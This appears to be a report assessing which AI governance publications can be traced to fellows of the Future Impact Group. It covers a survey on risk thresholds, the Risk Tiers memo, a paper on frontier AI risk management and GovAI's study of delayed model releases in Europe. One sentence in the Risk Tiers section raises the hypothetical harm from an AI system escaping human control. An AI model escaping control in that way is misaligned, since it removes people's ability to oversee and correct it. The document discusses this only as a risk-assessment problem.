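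Private work also leaves a fellow with less to show the next employer. Mehta offered reference letters to make up for this, which would help someone who already had a few publications. A newcomer with no writing samples would probably have done better working unpaid with Cheng or Hendrycks.

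## Which reports and policy outputs can be traced to the fellows?

Bosco Hung, a former master's student in international relations at Oxford, is the clearest example of an AI policy fellow with published results. In his CV, Hung (2026) lists two reports he co-wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the university. One surveys opinion on thresholds for advanced AI. The other is the memo *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025).

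Two later reports closely match project briefs from spring 2025, but there is no evidence so far that a fellow worked on either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers the same subject as Rob Trager's planned research agenda. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026) deals with Markus Anderljung's question about late AI releases.

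A shared subject is weak evidence that a publication came from a fellowship project, because project leads tend to offer projects in fields they already study. For example, FIG's Oxford Group on AI Policy advertised a project with Ben Bucknall of GovAI on giving auditors access to AI models. Bucknall had worked on model access before, so a later paper of his on the subject wouldn't show that a fellow had helped.

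| Link to FIG | Publication or project | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names a FIG fellow | *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) | Hung is a co-author and reviewed survey responses on this subject for FIG |
| Names a FIG fellow | *Risk Tiers*, by Caputo and colleagues | Hung is a co-author, but his CV doesn't connect the memo with FIG |
| Matches a brief | *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues | Trager is a co-author; no credit to FIG on the title page |
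| Matches a brief (provisional) | *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* | Published by Anderljung's organisation; full credits not checked |
| Matches a brief (provisional) | Korinek and McKelvey on AI GDP; Jacobs and Canedy on retraining; Cheng's essay series | Project leads' own later work; credits not checked |
| No public result found | International if-then commitments; lessons from algorithmic trading | One search of research papers for each |
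| Private by design | Mehta's memos for donors | The brief ruled out publication |
| Not checked | The other seven spring 2025 projects; compute verification (2024); the Oxford Group's projects | None |

The two projects with no public result may still have produced something. Lewis Hammond's project on algorithmic trading, for instance, could have led to a blog post or a briefing, which a search of research papers would miss.

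### Bosco Hung's reports

Hung was a FIG fellow supervised by Trager from November 2024 to May 2025, which fits the autumn 2024 round. Two online profiles, the University of Oxford's *Ho Ting Hung* and Tech Policy Press's *Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung*, also describe him as a research associate at FIG's Oxford Group on AI Policy. Hung may have supplied the text for both, so they aren't fully independent of the CV.

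For FIG, Hung studied how policymakers talk about AI safety and how they design technical and auditing rules. He also reviewed survey responses from more than 150 people in universities, civil society, government and business. The survey asked about thresholds, the "if" in an if-then commitment.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* has six authors, including Hung and Trager. It is the best-supported published result of the policy track because its subject matches Hung's task at FIG. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the experts surveyed generally agreed that multiple stakeholders should set the thresholds. That would be a change, since, as Caputo and colleagues point out, governments have mostly left AI companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

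GovAI presents the survey as the work of its own team members, and the Oxford Martin initiative published it. A reader who found it through either organisation would have little reason to connect it with FIG.

*Risk Tiers* appeared in June 2025, a month after Hung's fellowship ended. Caputo and Trager, who both led FIG projects, are among its fifteen authors. The memo draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and recommends sorting AI systems into tiers by the harm they are likely to do. Each tier would have precautions set in advance, so a company couldn't wait until it had a dangerous model to decide what to do.

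Caputo and colleagues prefer a method from nuclear power and aviation. A developer estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, then uses both estimates to choose a tier. In their illustration, a fairly minor harm might be acceptable at a likelihood of 85% but not at 95%, and a serious harm might be acceptable at 1% but not at 5%. A developer that can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level should not release the system.

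This works best where there are good records. Cybersecurity is a promising place to start, because organisations already report attacks and minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones. The harm from an AI system that escapes human control is much harder to estimate, because the possible outcomes vary widely.

Where numbers aren't possible, Caputo and colleagues recommend writing representative scenarios. The top tier would be a scenario that had fully come true, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. Developers would fall back on tests of what a model can do, the method most of them use now, only if scenarios also failed. These tests are fairly simple to run, but they don't show how much harm would follow if a safeguard failed.

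How Hung came to work on the memo is unclear. He may have joined through Trager and FIG, or through other contacts at Oxford. The title page lists names without affiliations, so only someone who had seen Hung's CV or profiles would connect the memo to the fellowship. Other fellows' work could easily be missed for the same reason.

In April 2025, while still at FIG, Hung published an opinion article in Tech Policy Press on the need for more focused discussion of AI safety. The topic is close to his FIG research on how policymakers talk about AI safety, but he was also a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, where his work covered AI safety debates too, so either fellowship could have led to the article.

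### The risk management agenda

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* has much the same purpose as the research agenda in Trager's spring 2025 brief. It appeared in February 2026, ten months after the planned date, with Trager as the last of its 29 authors.

Most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models. They usually start with a system's intended use, which is easy to define for software that reads X-rays but not for a chatbot that can write code, give medical advice and draft contracts. Ziosi and colleagues look for unsolved problems at five stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing the rest.

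They also classify each problem by its cause: scientists don't yet agree on the answer, AI companies' safety practices clash with established risk management, or everyone agrees on what to do but companies don't do it well. This is useful because more research could settle a scientific disagreement but would do little about a company that ignores accepted practice.

Ziosi and colleagues name the organisations best placed to work on each problem, but deliberately propose no solutions. They also warn that a short list of problems at one stage is not necessarily good news, because researchers may not understand that stage well enough to say what is wrong.

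The paper's title page lists the authors' affiliations and thanks five other people, but doesn't mention FIG. A fellow could still have been involved. Three authors and four of the people thanked are listed as independent, and a part-time fellow would probably be listed that way or under a university or employer. Fellows could also have drafted sections in spring 2025 that others later rewrote.

### The report on delayed AI releases

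*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Researchers at GovAI compared each one with its US release and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

The four companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%.

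The most capable models usually arrived without delay. The UK never waited for the model then ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it held the top rank, but EU developers could build the model into their own software as soon as Americans could.

The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three had no identified main cause.

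The figure of 68 seems to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. If so, there were 750 possible launches across the two markets, and regulation was the main reason for a late or missing model in about 7% of them. Regulation therefore accounts for most of the delays, but the great majority of models weren't delayed.

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, particularly the rules on training AI with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than those limited to text. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, so the laws themselves don't easily explain why the EU had more delays. The researchers think the likely reasons are tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If they are right, European regulators could prevent some delays by explaining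 the existing rules sooner.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any model. This is only weak evidence in the Act's favour. Its rules for general-purpose AI came into force in August 2025, so they covered only ten months of an eight-year dataset. The rules were also not due to become enforceable until August 2026, so companies didn't yet face penalties and had less reason to delay their models.

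Delays also became less common, perhaps because companies had built up their legal teams or regulators had clarified the rules. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or the UK late. By then companies were offering some powerful models, including Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. US export controls had also led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, a model it had made widely available. GovAI's researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than regulation, a possibility that Anderljung's brief did not mention.

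The evidence on causes is the weakest part of the report, because only the companies know why they waited. GovAI's summary of the findings doesn't mention lobbying, one of the explanations in Anderljung's brief. However, the researchers call their judgements tentative and accept that regulation may not have been the only cause. The report received extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

Each release counts equally toward the percentages, whether a company's flagship or a minor version. The results may not apply to smaller developers or to companies based outside the United States.

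The regulatory news service MLex covered the findings in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026). The story focused on the contrast between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Figueiredo also reported the researchers' warning that the AI Act could cause delays once enforcement began.

Markeviciute went further in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, an EU Tech Loop article that Euronews republished, writing that the rules were "stalling AI adoption". GovAI's figures don't support that, because they cover launch dates, not how many people or businesses use AI. Markeviciute also connected the findings with the Digital Omnibus, a proposal then before the European Parliament that would make EU data rules easier to apply to AI development.

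Markeviciute quotes one of the report's authors, John Lidiard, whom GovAI lists among the research scholars it took on in 2025, so GovAI's own researchers did at least part of the work. Neither Markeviciute's article nor GovAI's summary mentions FIG, but the full author list or acknowledgements could still name a fellow.

The project's scale suggests that any FIG contribution was early or partial. Checking 375 releases in two markets, at ten minutes per release in each market, would take 125 hours, slightly more than the maximum a fellow would normally work in twelve weeks. The data also run for about a year after the spring 2025 fellowships should have ended. A fellow could have started the dataset or tested the method, but probably couldn't have finished the report without staying on much longer.

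### FIG's claims about earlier fellows

In its autumn 2024 call for applicants, before the spring 2025 projects began, the Future Impact Group (FIG) said participants had written blog posts for think tanks and co-authored papers under consideration at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It said they had also written confidential policy memos to support meetings with American, European and Chinese cloud computing companies, and that former participants had received offers from OpenAI, the UK's AI policy team and GovAI.

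The call doesn't give names, titles or numbers, so readers can't tell how many people received offers. The claims also cover the whole fellowship, which once included global health, so some of the blog posts may not have been about AI policy, or about AI at all.

The conference papers would be the easiest results to check, but FIG has not published their titles. "Under consideration" means only that the papers had been submitted, and both conferences reject most submissions. The papers are also the least likely of these results to come from the policy track. The same call advertised projects with Google DeepMind researchers on the limits of interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on debate as a way to supervise AI. Technical work like this is more likely than policy research to produce machine learning papers.

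The cloud memos were almost certainly policy work. Cloud companies rent out the chips that developers use to train AI, so they may be able to see who is using large amounts of computing power and refuse dangerous customers. Konstantin Pilz, a project lead at the Oxford Group on AI Policy, studied the regulation of these companies and their data centres, so the group is a plausible source of the memos. But FIG hasn't said who wrote them or which organisation held the meetings.

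Outsiders can't judge the quality of a confidential memo or tell whether anyone at the meeting used it. FIG could make the claim more credible without revealing the memos' contents, for instance by naming the host of the meetings or asking it to confirm that fellows had helped.

Public career profiles could confirm the job offers that people accepted, but they wouldn't show how much FIG had helped. Hung's career illustrates this problem. In November 2025, six months after leaving FIG, he began working with MIT FutureTech, a research group for which he later co-wrote a review of AI governance documents. He also joined a research programme at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, and in 2026 he supervised fellows on an AI safety project at another organisation, Impact First.

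FIG may well have helped him get there, since he left with a publication on the same subject and experience working under a senior researcher. But before FIG, he had joined an AI policy fellowship run by a student group at Berkeley, and he was at the Oxford China Policy Lab for most of his time at FIG. With that other experience, he would probably have got into AI policy anyway.
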